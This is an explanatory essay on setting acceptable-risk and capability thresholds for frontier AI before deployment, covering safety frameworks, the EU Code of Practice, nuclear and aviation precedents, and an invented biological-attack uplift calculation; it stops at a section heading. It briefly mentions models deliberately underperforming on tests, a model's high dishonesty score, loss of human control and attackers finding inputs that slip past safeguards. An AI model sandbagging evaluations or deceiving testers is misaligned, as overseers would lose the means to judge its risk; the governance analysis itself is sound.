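# Acceptable-risk thresholds set before deployment for technologies that advance in leaps

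## What it means to set a risk threshold in advance, and the argument against it

An ex ante threshold is a limit that a developer or regulator sets before a system is built or released, with a stated consequence for crossing it. In civil aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts catastrophic failures only at a rate below one per billion flight hours. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (Papadatos, 2025) converts that into one such event in about 114,000 years of continuous flying by a single aircraft. Developers of advanced AI took up the practice in September 2023, when the US company Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework. A safety framework is a document in which a developer states its danger levels, tests and precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI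 models, counts twelve companies with such a document by December 2025. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, brought the same method into European regulation, though *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that it binds only the companies that sign it. But AI models change much faster than aircraft, and sometimes abruptly, so a limit written for one generation of models may fit the next one badly.

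METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives an example of such a limit. METR wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the Code. One of its danger levels covers models that could carry out damaging cyberattacks by themselves at no greater cost than hiring human experts. Nobody can measure that directly, so METR counts a model as reaching this level once it can solve, with 50% reliability, offensive hacking challenges that would take a median human expert eight hours. Testers must first make a serious effort at elicitation, which means bringing out the most the model can do, because a weaker effort could make a dangerous model look harmless.

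Before it develops a model that strong, the company must guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough to stop most attackers from stealing them. Before it gives outsiders access, it must verify the identity of customers who want the advanced hacking abilities, watch for criminal use, ban offenders, and do its best to train and filter the model so that it refuses harmful requests. If the risk is still unacceptable, the company may not proceed until it adds further precautions, and it must restrict, withdraw or recall a model already on the market. METR warns that the listed precautions may not be enough. The Code does not prescribe them, and each developer writes its own.

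### Tiers, criteria and three kinds of threshold

EU law calls these dangers systemic risks. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. Signatories of the Code must always assess four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour.

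METR's cyber level is a risk tier, one of several ordered levels of danger that a developer ties in advance to required precautions. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting at Oxford, defines tiers by the harm one should expect from a system. To decide whether to release a model, the developer also needs an acceptance criterion, a rule for judging whether a risk is low enough to proceed. In METR's sample, the rule is based on test results, estimates of how likely and how large the harm would be, the strength of the precautions, and a safety margin, which is the distance the developer keeps between the level at which it acts and the level it judges unacceptable. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes the Code as also combining tiers with a safety margin. Reaching the cyber tier therefore triggers required precautions, and the model can still be released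 if they are good enough.

Developers can state the limit in different terms. A risk threshold gives a probability and a severity of harm, as the aviation figure does. For AI, METR quotes a proposed limit of a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. A capability threshold names something the model can do, such as solving the eight-hour hacking challenges, as a stand-in for risk. A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. EU regulators currently presume that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

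The closer a unit is to actual harm, the harder it is to measure. A company can count its training operations, but the count indicates little about what the model will do in the hands of a criminal. The public would like to know the probability of mass casualties, but no test yields it. Most developers have settled on capability thresholds as a compromise, and nine of the twelve frameworks that METR surveyed contain them. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, concedes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that capabilities are an indirect proxy for risk, but holds that they are a better one than compute. One practical reason for their popularity, according to Caputo and colleagues, is that capability tests are fairly simple to run and spare the developer from making uncertain estimates of how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. But somebody still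 had to judge that an eight-hour hacking task, and not a two-hour or forty-hour one, marks the point where serious damage becomes likely.

EU law uses two of these units in sequence. Compute determines which developers must assess systemic risk, and the developers' own capability tiers then determine what they must do about it.

### Three senses of "leap"

People who say that AI advances in leaps may mean different things. A leap is a change much larger than expected from the earlier trend over the same period, and its importance for a threshold depends on which quantity changed.

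The underlying ability may itself jump. In the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2024) cites a model that at first failed completely at logic and mathematics questions, then answered them almost perfectly after only more training. He compares such jumps to water freezing at a certain temperature.

The leap may instead be in the measured score, which can jump while ability climbs steadily. In an invented test, a model must get ten steps right in a row and earns no credit for nine. If it gets each step right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it passes about 11% of the time (0.8 to the tenth power). If it gets each step right 95% of the time, it passes about 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the pass rate will report a sudden breakthrough. Scores can also stay flat while ability grows, once a model answers nearly everything on a test correctly.

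Consequences can leap too, even when the model has not changed. Caputo and colleagues stress that the danger depends on who uses a system and in what surroundings. If a developer connected an existing model to new tools, or a criminal group worked out how to exploit it, harm could rise steeply while test scores stayed the same. Conversely, a model could become far better at nuclear physics overnight and, by the reasoning in METR's sample, add almost nothing to the danger. The sample leaves nuclear weapons out of its weapons tier because nuclear material is so hard to obtain that no help from a model would overcome the difficulty.

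For the cyber tier, the developer wants to know about ability, which matters because it could lead to damage to hospitals or power grids. The eight-hour challenges produce the score. Evidence of a leap in ability, score or damage is weak evidence of a leap in the other two.

### The case for fixing the limit early

A developer about to release a model has already paid for training, and its competitors are usually not far behind, so it is a poor time to start asking how much risk would be too much. The Code lets developers choose their own acceptable level, but CSET argues that writing it down beforehand keeps them from adjusting it to suit a particular launch. Papadatos, who gave feedback while experts were drafting the Code, calls this "pre-commitment". Caputo and colleagues see a use for it even when no one is tempted to cheat, because naming an unacceptable level makes people face the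 question of how much risk they will take. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that companies specify thresholds and precautions in advance so that they are prepared before more dangerous systems arrive.

A threshold set in advance also lets outsiders check whether a company keeps its word. In August 2025 xAI, the developer of the Grok models, published a rule that it would not deploy a model with a dishonesty rate above 50% on a test called MASK. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* (Gallagher, 2026) reports that one week later the company released a coding model that scored 71.9%. xAI answered that the rule did not apply to a model made for coding. Outsiders can dispute that answer only because xAI had published a specific number. Most commitments are less exact. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*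 (2025), an assessment of the documents of twelve developers, found many so vague that a reader would struggle to tell whether the company had kept them.

The third consideration comes from Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he recalls that when he worked with METR on such policies in 2023, one aim was to create "forcing functions". A company that has publicly tied a dangerous ability to a certain safeguard will work hard to have the safeguard ready, if only to avoid embarrassment. He credits Anthropic's policy with making its models harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons than they would otherwise have been. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because it is an insider's judgement about what would have happened without the policy. But the claim concerns a specific safeguard, and he makes it in an essay that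 is largely critical of the old policy.

All of this assumes that the limit does not change. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* objected that a company that can change a commitment whenever it likes has not committed to anything. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, had doubted that the company would ever pause, and the pledge had an escape clause. They still thought the pledge had some value, because breaking it in public would have badly hurt the company.

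### The argument that thresholds become paperwork

Critics accept that setting a limit early is sensible for a technology that does not change, but they object to doing so for advanced AI.

1. A model's abilities can pass a limit between two checks.
2. Developers are relying on tests that researchers built for earlier systems, and these may not register the crossing.
3. Tiers name only the risks that somebody has already imagined.
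4. The people who set the limits and check them gain from showing that they have complied.

Therefore the tiers turn into formal compliance: developers meet the documented requirements without reducing the risk that the requirements are about.

This argument combines points from several writers. Kolt comes closest to stating it in full, but he was writing about AI regulation in general, before the Code existed. The others each make part of the argument, and some of them support thresholds.

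Kolt describes progress in AI as "not linear, but erratic", with abilities that emerge without warning. Sudden gains would be a problem for a threshold that relies on periodic checks. In METR's sample, the developer runs light checks at set points, for instance whenever effective compute (training compute adjusted for improvements in method) doubles, and a full assessment before release. This schedule works only if a model that passes one check just below the point of action gains no more than the safety margin before the next. The objection assumes that a model will sometimes gain more. That assumption is false if checks are frequent enough or the margin is wide enough, however fast the technology moves over a year. A related complaint concerns the rules themselves. The European think tank interface observes that very specific rules for a fast-moving technology may go out of date before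 they take effect, and Karnofsky makes a similar point about companies, which can find themselves bound to measures that no longer serve safety.

The basic reason to doubt the tests, as Kolt points out, is that we observe only the capabilities we actively test. Caputo and colleagues say that capability evaluations give lower bounds. Solving the hacking challenge shows that a model has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too if the testers didn't find the right way to draw it out. They add that tests can miss danger in models with a jagged profile, strong at some tasks and oddly weak at neighbouring ones. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) raises the issue for the Code, asking in its subtitle whether anyone can trust benchmarking for EU compliance. A further claim is that the tests are old, and METR's sample shows how that could happen. Its tier for chemical and biological weapons uses the performance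 of three 2025 models as a yardstick, because their developers had decided, as a precaution, that the models might have reached a comparable danger level. That was reasonable in August 2025, but the yardstick may not be able to sort much stronger models. The claim that the tests are old fails if developers update them as quickly as the models improve.

Some people who favour tiers agree with the critics about unimagined risks. Caputo and colleagues expect advanced AI to bring "unknown unknown" risks that nobody now anticipates, and Kolt calls protection against unknown risks from unknown capabilities notoriously difficult. A separate complaint, often made alongside this one, is that the lists omit well-known risks. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the Code's four compulsory risks make almost no reference to fundamental rights. Hugging Face, a company that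 hosts open AI models, feared in *EU AI Act*, its comment on the Code's first draft, that work on the named categories would draw attention away from risks with better evidence behind them. Such omissions are choices that drafters can reverse by adding the missing risks, but they cannot list a danger nobody has thought of. The premise in its strict form therefore concerns only unimagined dangers. It would lose its force if open-ended testing, which METR's sample includes, reliably found new dangers in time.

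The premise about incentives has the most direct testimony behind it. Gallagher, whose organisation, the Midas Project, tracks companies' safety policies, objects that the party with most to gain from a release also defines what is safe enough and judges whether the model meets that standard. Karnofsky reports "an enormous amount of pressure" at Anthropic to declare that its models lacked the relevant abilities, because under the old policy a finding that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. He adds that he does not think the company made any unreasonable calls. Williams and Freund describe the same perverse incentive and expect Anthropic to go on "grading its own homework" under the new policy. The premise would weaken if independent bodies set the limits or ran the tests, provided they did not depend on the companies' goodwill.

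Gallagher states the conclusion most plainly, writing that recent laws built on safety frameworks have produced accountability on paper without a mechanism to check it. *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), accuses the leading laboratories of presenting themselves as responsible managers of risk without showing their work. MIRI thinks disaster is the most likely outcome of building superintelligent AI. Karnofsky makes a milder version of the argument, about ordinary staff. He writes that people who must implement a safeguard that seems unreasonable to them may work hard to follow its letter but neglect its spirit.

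The argument is strongest when bad incentives combine with a measurement that nobody can settle, because a developer can then choose the convenient reading without lying. Models could advance faster than the checks, with stale tests and gaps in the lists, while everyone involved still wanted to find danger and was not penalized for reporting it. Thresholds would then fail from time to time, and people would repair them after each failure. Thresholds become mere paperwork only if people also have a reason to leave broken ones alone, and only the incentives provide one. Even if the incentives are as bad as Gallagher says, a company would have little room to misreport if tests were current, checks were frequent and outsiders could repeat them.

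Karnofsky believes Anthropic has been in roughly that position. In May 2025 it switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to produce weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. His remedy was to loosen the link between thresholds and automatic consequences, so that a company could report danger without having to stop. Gallagher, starting from much the same facts, wants someone other than the companies to write the standards. Papadatos wants future regulation to set explicit limits on acceptable risk, as aviation regulation does.

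## How an acceptable level of risk is chosen and turned into a tier

Regulators of older industries usually started with the risks people already faced and asked how much a new one should be allowed to add. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals say that an average person living near a reactor should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents Americans face. The NRC applied the same 0.1% goal to cancer deaths caused by a plant's operation, relative to cancer deaths from all other causes. If ordinary accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 people each year, a reactor accident should add a yearly risk of no more than 1 in 2 million.

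The Commission wanted to define an acceptable level of risk and believed that saying what counted as safe enough would give the public more confidence in reactors, its secretary recalled in a memorandum (Chilk (1990), in *SECY-89-102*). The goals mainly guide the NRC's own decisions about whether existing plants need new safety measures, and they are not a regulation. They do not cover workers, the environment or what the NRC calls safeguards matters. The NRC (1998) noted that Chernobyl had shown environmental damage to be a major consequence of an accident, and that a yearly average can hide short periods when a plant is much more dangerous than usual.

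Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) stated its limits as absolute numbers. In February 1988, HSE published a comparison of nuclear risks with other risks, as recommended by Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. The 1992 edition divided risk into three regions, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, gives the figures for a member of the public near a nuclear plant. A yearly risk of death above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth, a standard known as "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

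For radiation workers, the ceiling on the risk of death is 1 in 1,000 a year. No instrument can measure that risk directly, so British law limits the radiation dose to 20 millisieverts a year. According to guidance from the University of Glasgow, a worker who received the full dose every year would not pass the 1 in 1,000 risk until retirement age, and their average yearly risk over a working life would be about 1 in 1,300. A capability threshold for AI is also meant to turn a limit on risk into something measurable, but nobody has data linking a model's test score to deaths that is comparable to the decades of health research on people exposed to radiation.

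Even in the nuclear industry, only part of the risk calculation comes from accident records. Death registers show how many people die in ordinary accidents or of cancer, so the benchmark is solid. But serious reactor accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate their probability by counting them. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, in which they list the chains of failures that could damage a reactor core and combine the probabilities. The resulting estimates can change greatly. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2019), an advocacy group critical of the industry's methods, cites Sequoyah and Watts Bar, two Tennessee plants with the same design and owner. Watts Bar was once estimated to be about 13 times as likely as Sequoyah to have an accident, but recalculation reduced that to twice as likely.

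### Limits for disasters

A thousand separate deaths and one accident that kills a thousand people can represent the same risk to the average person, so a limit on individual risk is not enough to control catastrophes. Regulators deal with this by drawing a frequency-consequence (F-N) curve. The horizontal axis shows a number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows how often per year accidents kill at least that many people, F. The limit is a line that slopes downwards, because larger accidents must be rarer. If the permitted frequency falls tenfold each time the death toll rises tenfold, frequency multiplied by deaths stays constant along the line. A steeper line means the regulator is especially averse to large disasters.

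Countries have set very different limits. Koessler and colleagues report figures for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, Britain's Health and Safety Commission treats a frequency above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as acceptable. The Swiss environment office's corresponding limits for fixed installations and tunnels are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion, which are 100,000 times stricter. Some of the gap may come from what each limit covers, since a limit on one tunnel should be tighter than a limit on a whole country's traffic. The US rocket-launch regulator also changed what its limits cover. It used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together, which is about the same total.

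Most regulators seem to have taken their risk thresholds from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues found two other methods, which are looking at the risks people accept in daily life, such as driving, and weighing costs against benefits. Few regulators have weighed costs against benefits systematically. Shipping regulators tried it by calculating aviation's economic benefit per death and applying that ratio to ships. They chose aviation because it had good statistics and an excellent safety record. AI has no such record, and the shipping exercise measured benefit by company revenue, which would miss much of the value of a scientific discovery.

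### From a risk limit to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues recommend that AI developers set a risk threshold but base most of their decisions on capability thresholds derived from it. The developer first names a harm and states how likely and how severe it is allowed to be. It then builds a risk model of the ways an AI model's abilities could lead to that harm, and uses it to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and testers then mainly check whether a model has reached it.

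Developers need this indirect approach because estimates of AI risk are too poor to settle whether to release a model. There are few past incidents to learn from, and knowledge is split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might want to misuse them. Even so, a developer that sets capability thresholds without basing them on a risk limit may unknowingly tolerate far more danger from cyberattacks than from biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues also thought companies were asking whether a capability could cause a catastrophe but neglecting how likely that was, which can make a threshold too strict. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) still lists the missing link between thresholds and actual harm as unsolved.

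A risk threshold such as "no more than 100 expected deaths a year" means the same thing for every generation of models, even if the technology leaps. The corresponding capability threshold can change whenever attackers, defences or the models themselves change, and must then be derived again. Koessler and colleagues therefore want developers to keep estimating risk directly as well, in case a capability threshold is wrong or out of date. Under their proposal, a high estimate might oblige the company to inform its board or a regulator, or to run more tests, but would not automatically stop it from going ahead.

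They concede that a fixed risk limit gives a company more reason to produce a low estimate, because it can no longer decide after the fact that a high risk is acceptable. One remedy they suggest is to have separate assessors each judge one stage of a biological attack, from the idea to the release, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total estimate.

In the Oxford memo on risk tiers, Caputo and colleagues go further and propose defining the tiers themselves by probability and severity wherever possible. For example, they suggest that a 1% chance of serious harm might be acceptable while a 5% chance might not. They think cyber risk is the best candidate for such numbers, partly because organisations already report many attacks. They also expect AI to be able to break into weakly defended systems before strongly defended ones, so small harms would give warning of large ones.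 That warning would come only if AI's abilities grew slowly enough for someone to notice the small attacks before larger ones became possible.

Where nobody can produce a defensible number, Caputo and colleagues would describe a harmful scenario, then define the top tier by its full occurrence and the lower tiers by its partial occurrence. They would use capability tiers only as a last resort. UK regulators have long faced risks they could not quantify, and *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* applies the three HSE classes to those risks too. Caputo and colleagues would also add a safety margin that matches the likely measurement error and widens in the higher tiers. To return a model to an acceptable tier, a developer could choose whichever safeguards reduced the risk enough at the lowest cost. Alternatively, a regulator could prescribe the safeguards, which Caputo and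 colleagues think may be better while the science is young or if the regulator does not trust the company's judgement.

### What experts agree on

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed opinion on many of these ideas in autumn 2024 and published the results in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. They invited 379 people, most of them from the OECD's network of AI experts, and 166 took part. Participants could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A separate public consultation drew 45 participants.

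| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay under a threshold | 1.44 |
| Reliable methods for estimating risk are lacking | 1.23 |
| Risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions | 1.22 |
| Capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds | 0.54 |
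| Some thresholds should use training compute | 0.28 |
| Crossing a risk threshold should trigger a strict rule, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |

Experts were fairly sure that risk estimates should influence decisions, but evenly balanced on whether they should ever determine them. The derivation that Koessler and colleagues propose got only mild support, and people in the private sector were neutral (−0.08, against 0.70 for everyone else). Experts disagreed most about compute thresholds, and next most about whether a capability threshold should determine if development pauses.

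Participants agreed that thresholds should be "future-proof" (1.47), but they may not have agreed on what that means. Schuett and colleagues meant that thresholds should be updated often, but some respondents may have thought it meant that thresholds should survive technological change without frequent updates. The researchers also did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool for AI, and they acknowledge that their questions may have implied that thresholds are suitable. Schuett had also co-written the proposal by Koessler and colleagues. The results are better evidence about which thresholds specialists prefer than about whether thresholds work.

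### A worked example

These numbers are invented. Suppose that people make ten attempts a year at a biological attack, that each attempt has a 0.01% chance of success, and that a success kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 10 × 0.0001 × 100,000, or 100 deaths a year. If a company then releases a model that raises the chance of success to 0.1%, the expected toll becomes 1,000 deaths a year, so the model adds 900.

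A regulator might decide that a model may add at most 100 expected deaths. If attackers make ten attempts and each success kills 100,000 people, every extra 0.01 percentage points in the chance of success adds 100 expected deaths. The chance of success may therefore rise from 0.01% to at most 0.02%. This turns the risk threshold into a limit on uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task that comes from using a model. Here, the model may at most double an attacker's chance of success. Testers must still find out which test result corresponds to a doubling.

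A limit stated as an average can sound stricter than it is. In most years nobody would die, but the hypothetical regulator's limit of 100 expected deaths a year permits an additional 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a disaster that kills 100,000 people. Under Britain's limit for dangerous transport, accidents that kill 1,000 people are unacceptable if they happen more than once in 10,000 years. The hypothetical regulator would accept a disaster that kills 100 times as many people and happens ten times as often.

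Each input is also uncertain. The table shows what happens if one input is ten times higher or lower than estimated and the rest are right.

| True value | Deaths the model adds per year | Success chance the limit allows |
|---|---|---|
| All estimates correct | 900 | 0.02% |
| 100 attempts a year | 9,000 | 0.011% |
| 1 attempt a year | 90 | 0.11% |
| 1,000,000 deaths per success | 9,000 | 0.011% |
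| 10,000 deaths per success | 90 | 0.11% |
| 0.1% success without the model | 0 | 0.11% |
| 0.001% success without the model | 990 | 0.011% |
| 1% success with the model | 9,900 | 0.02% |
| 0.01% success with the model | 0 | 0.02% |

If the estimated number of attempts is ten times too high, the model's added toll drops from nine times the limit to just under it. If attempts and deaths per success are both wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the added toll could be as low as 9 or as high as 90,000. The baseline is also open to dispute, since "without the model" may or may not include rival models already on the market.

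*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) argues that assessors should give likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of pretending to be precise. This is more honest, and it is useful when the whole band lies on one side of the limit, but in this example the band often straddles it. A developer that followed the Oxford advice on safety margins and wanted to guard against a tenfold underestimate of attempts would have to act at 0.011%, which leaves almost no room for any uplift.

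### What a clean test can prove

Suppose testers want to show directly that attackers with the model succeed no more than 0.02% of the time. They run n independent trials and see no successes. If the true chance of success is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which that probability equals 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the bound is about 3/n.

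Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three divided by 0.0002 is 15,000, so the testers need about 15,000 trials without a success. One success would raise the number to nearly 24,000. The trials must also be independent and realistic. Fifteen thousand rewordings of fifty questions would not be independent, and no laboratory could stage 15,000 serious attempts at a biological attack. The test would also count against harmless models. If attackers already succeed 0.01% of the time without help, a model that adds nothing would complete 15,000 trials without a success only about 22% of the time.

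Engineers cannot test an aircraft long enough to show that its failure rate is below aviation's limit of one per billion hours, because that would take 3 billion hours without a failure. They instead calculate the rate for the whole aircraft from the rates of its parts. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that this method is hard to copy for neural networks, because nobody can divide them into components with known failure rates.

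Testers can, however, divide the attacker's task into stages. If an attack has four stages and an attacker has a 10% chance of getting through each, the overall chance is 0.01%. If a model raises the chance at each stage to about 18%, the overall chance rises to about 0.1%. A few hundred trials per stage, with and without the model, could detect that change. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% per stage, which would bring the overall chance to the invented limit of 0.02%, would take thousands. Multiplying the chances is valid only if testers estimate each stage for attackers who have already completed the earlier ones. Still, this is the most practical way to connect a test result to a risk limit, and it shows how a moderate gain in ability could produce a leap in harm.

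### Certifying a failure rate

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose turning statistical tests into a formal certificate. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer would then take random examples, make many slightly altered versions of each, and record how close the system came to a wrong answer. The developer would fit a bell curve to these measurements to estimate how often the system would fail, average the results, and add a margin for statistical error. The system would pass if the resulting upper bound was within the authority's limit. The tester does not need to see inside the model, and anyone with access to it can repeat the test.

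The method can estimate failure rates from near misses, without waiting for failures, but it still can't estimate very low rates in practice. Levy and Perl use a car's emergency braking system as their example, with a limit of one failure per billion hours. In a separate calculation, they use 99% confidence. They say that a standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the necessary sample size, which is n = ln(1/α) / 2t², where α is the permitted chance of being wrong and t is the margin of error. For a margin of one in a billion and 99% confidence, n is about 2.3 billion billion images. The result is also a failure rate per image, which somebody would still have to convert into a rate per hour. Levy and Perl leave certification of a real deployed system to future work.

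The proposal fits general-purpose AI even less well. It assumes that near misses follow a bell curve, but they often do not when language models are given text with typing errors. The estimates can still be close. In one check, the method gave 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. But that error of 0.17 percentage points is more than eight times the 0.02% in the worked example.

The certificate's main assumption is that future use will resemble the test. Levy and Perl say that it lapses if real conditions move outside the agreed range, and that the developer must test again after any material update. They also exclude malicious attacks, because the method treats failures as random accidents. Attackers don't pick inputs at random, and one who finds the one request in a million that gets past a model's safeguards can send it repeatedly. This kind of certification could work for a braking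 camera that meets ordinary glare and scratches, but it leaves out the main risk with weapons and cyberattacks, which comes from people deliberately looking for rare failures.

### Who may choose the level

Levy and Perl are right, though, that setting the limit is a separate decision that cannot be made by testing. The Code leaves that decision to developers, but among the experts surveyed, letting companies alone set thresholds was the least popular of all 98 statements (−1.43). The experts also opposed leaving the task to governments alone (−0.42) and favoured panels that include governments, companies, researchers, civil society and the people affected (1.08).

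Caputo and colleagues accept that developers, who know the technology best, are well placed to manage its risks. But they argue that this knowledge does not entitle a company to decide how much danger other people should live with, especially when competitors are pressing it to cut corners. Limits set for each company separately also do not cap the total risk the public bears from all developers. If ten developers each stayed just below a limit of 100 expected deaths, the total could approach 1,000.

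Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to choose an acceptable level of risk, and the nuclear record offers some support. According to the NRC's history of its safety goals, industry bodies proposed their own goals before the Commission settled on its version. When HSE extended its nuclear criteria to other industries, it consulted the public and received more than 150 responses, according to *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. Companies and citizens could argue for a number, but a public authority had to adopt it and answer for it. However, industries can influence their regulators, and some survey participants doubted that the wider public knows enough to contribute much.

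An acceptable level of risk is harder to choose for AI because the risk crosses borders. The NRC's goals concern people near a reactor, who live under the government that sets the limit. A model released in California could help an attacker in any country. No national regulator answers to everyone at risk, which is a reason to set limits internationally, or at least to let other countries question the limits a regulator adopts.

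Choosing the limit would also achieve little if the developer still controlled the estimates. In the worked example, a company could accept a public limit of 100 deaths, assume one attack a year when the best estimate was ten, and release the model unchanged. Governments know more than companies about how many groups are trying to build such weapons, so they would have to supply that figure, or at least check it, for a publicly chosen limit to be binding.

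## How the EU Code of Practice turns acceptable risk into a procedure

The EU's Code of Practice prescribes how each AI developer chooses a risk limit, applies it to a model and explains the result to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code sets no numerical limit itself, whereas the American and British nuclear regulators chose their own limits and published the numbers.

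The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out these steps. The Commission had appointed them as independent experts, and they spent nine months on the text, according to a statement by the chairs reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They took several rounds of comments from developers, civil society and other experts. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* refined the commitments in response to comments on the second draft but kept the objectives. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter. Signing and following the Code does not by itself prove that a company complies with the AI Act.

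### From a list of risks to an estimate

Suppose a company has signed the Code and wants to release a model. Like METR's imaginary developer, it has a cyber tier that starts when a model can solve eight-hour hacking challenges half the time.

The company first lists the risks the model might pose, including the four compulsory ones (Measure 2.1). It must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and list any that fit the legal definition of a systemic risk. For each listed risk, it then writes scenarios of how the harm could happen (Measure 2.2). In a cyber scenario, for example, a criminal gang might use the model to find flaws in hospital software. The Code requires only that the number of scenarios and their level of detail be "appropriate".

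Next, the company tests the model (Measure 3.2). The Code does not name any particular test, but it requires methods that are at least "state of the art", defined as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what most developers already do. Testers must work at least as hard to bring out the model's abilities as the attackers in the scenario would, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. They must have enough time, for example 20 business days for most risks. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless the company searches early and finds nobody qualified. In that case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

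The company then combines the scenarios and test results in a model of the risk (Measure 3.3) and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be (Measure 3.4). It may give a numerical range, such as a percentage chance of a certain amount of damage in euros. It may instead call the risk "moderate" or describe it as unlikely but high in impact. Outsiders can't easily compare an estimate given in words with a limit or with another company's estimate.

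### What Measure 4.1 requires

Under Measure 4.1, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. For each risk on its list, it must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do. It may also use other metrics, such as a model's tendency to behave in a certain way or an estimate of risk. The tiers must include at least one that the model being assessed has not reached.

A company may use a different kind of acceptance criterion only if tiers are unsuitable for the risk and the risk is not one of the four compulsory ones. For example, it could have a panel of psychiatrists judge a risk to public mental health if it showed that tiers would not work there. Cyber risk is one of the compulsory four, so the company could not replace its cyber tiers with a panel of security experts.

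The company must also explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk from the model, and justify why this ensures that the risks are acceptable. When it applies them, it must include a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- The model's abilities may improve after the assessment.
- The tests may have failed to bring out everything the model can do, or similar assessments may have been inaccurate in the past.
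- Attackers may get around the safeguards or disable them.

In the cyber example, the company might apply the tier's precautions once a model can solve four-hour challenges, rather than waiting until it can solve eight-hour ones. Samwald and colleagues give no formula for the margin, which again must be "appropriate".

The Code does not define "acceptable". One company could start its top cyber tier at eight-hour challenges and another at forty-hour challenges, and both could comply if each justified its choice well enough. The AI Office can reject a weak justification, but it has no official figure to compare it with. METR does not believe that its sample framework makes risks acceptable. This does not quite prove that the Code is too lenient, because METR also doubts that the sample meets the Code's state-of-the-art requirement, so the AI Office might reject a real framework like it.

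Koessler and colleagues propose deriving each capability threshold from a stated limit on risk. Measure 4.1 of the Code resembles this proposal. It requires a company to produce both tiers and risk estimates, and to take the estimates into account, but the company need not state a maximum probability of harm and derive the tiers from it.

The rule that one tier must remain unreached matters most after a leap in ability. If the company's highest cyber tier starts at eight-hour challenges and its new model solves twenty-hour ones, the company must define a higher tier before it can complete the assessment. This stops a developer from assuming that the highest tier on an old scale represents the greatest possible danger.

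However, the company may write the new tier after it has seen the model's scores, because the Code allows it to revise its framework at any time, provided it records how and why. The company would then be setting the tier before release but already knowing what it would lose under a strict limit, which defeats much of the purpose of setting limits early.

### Release and the report to the AI Office

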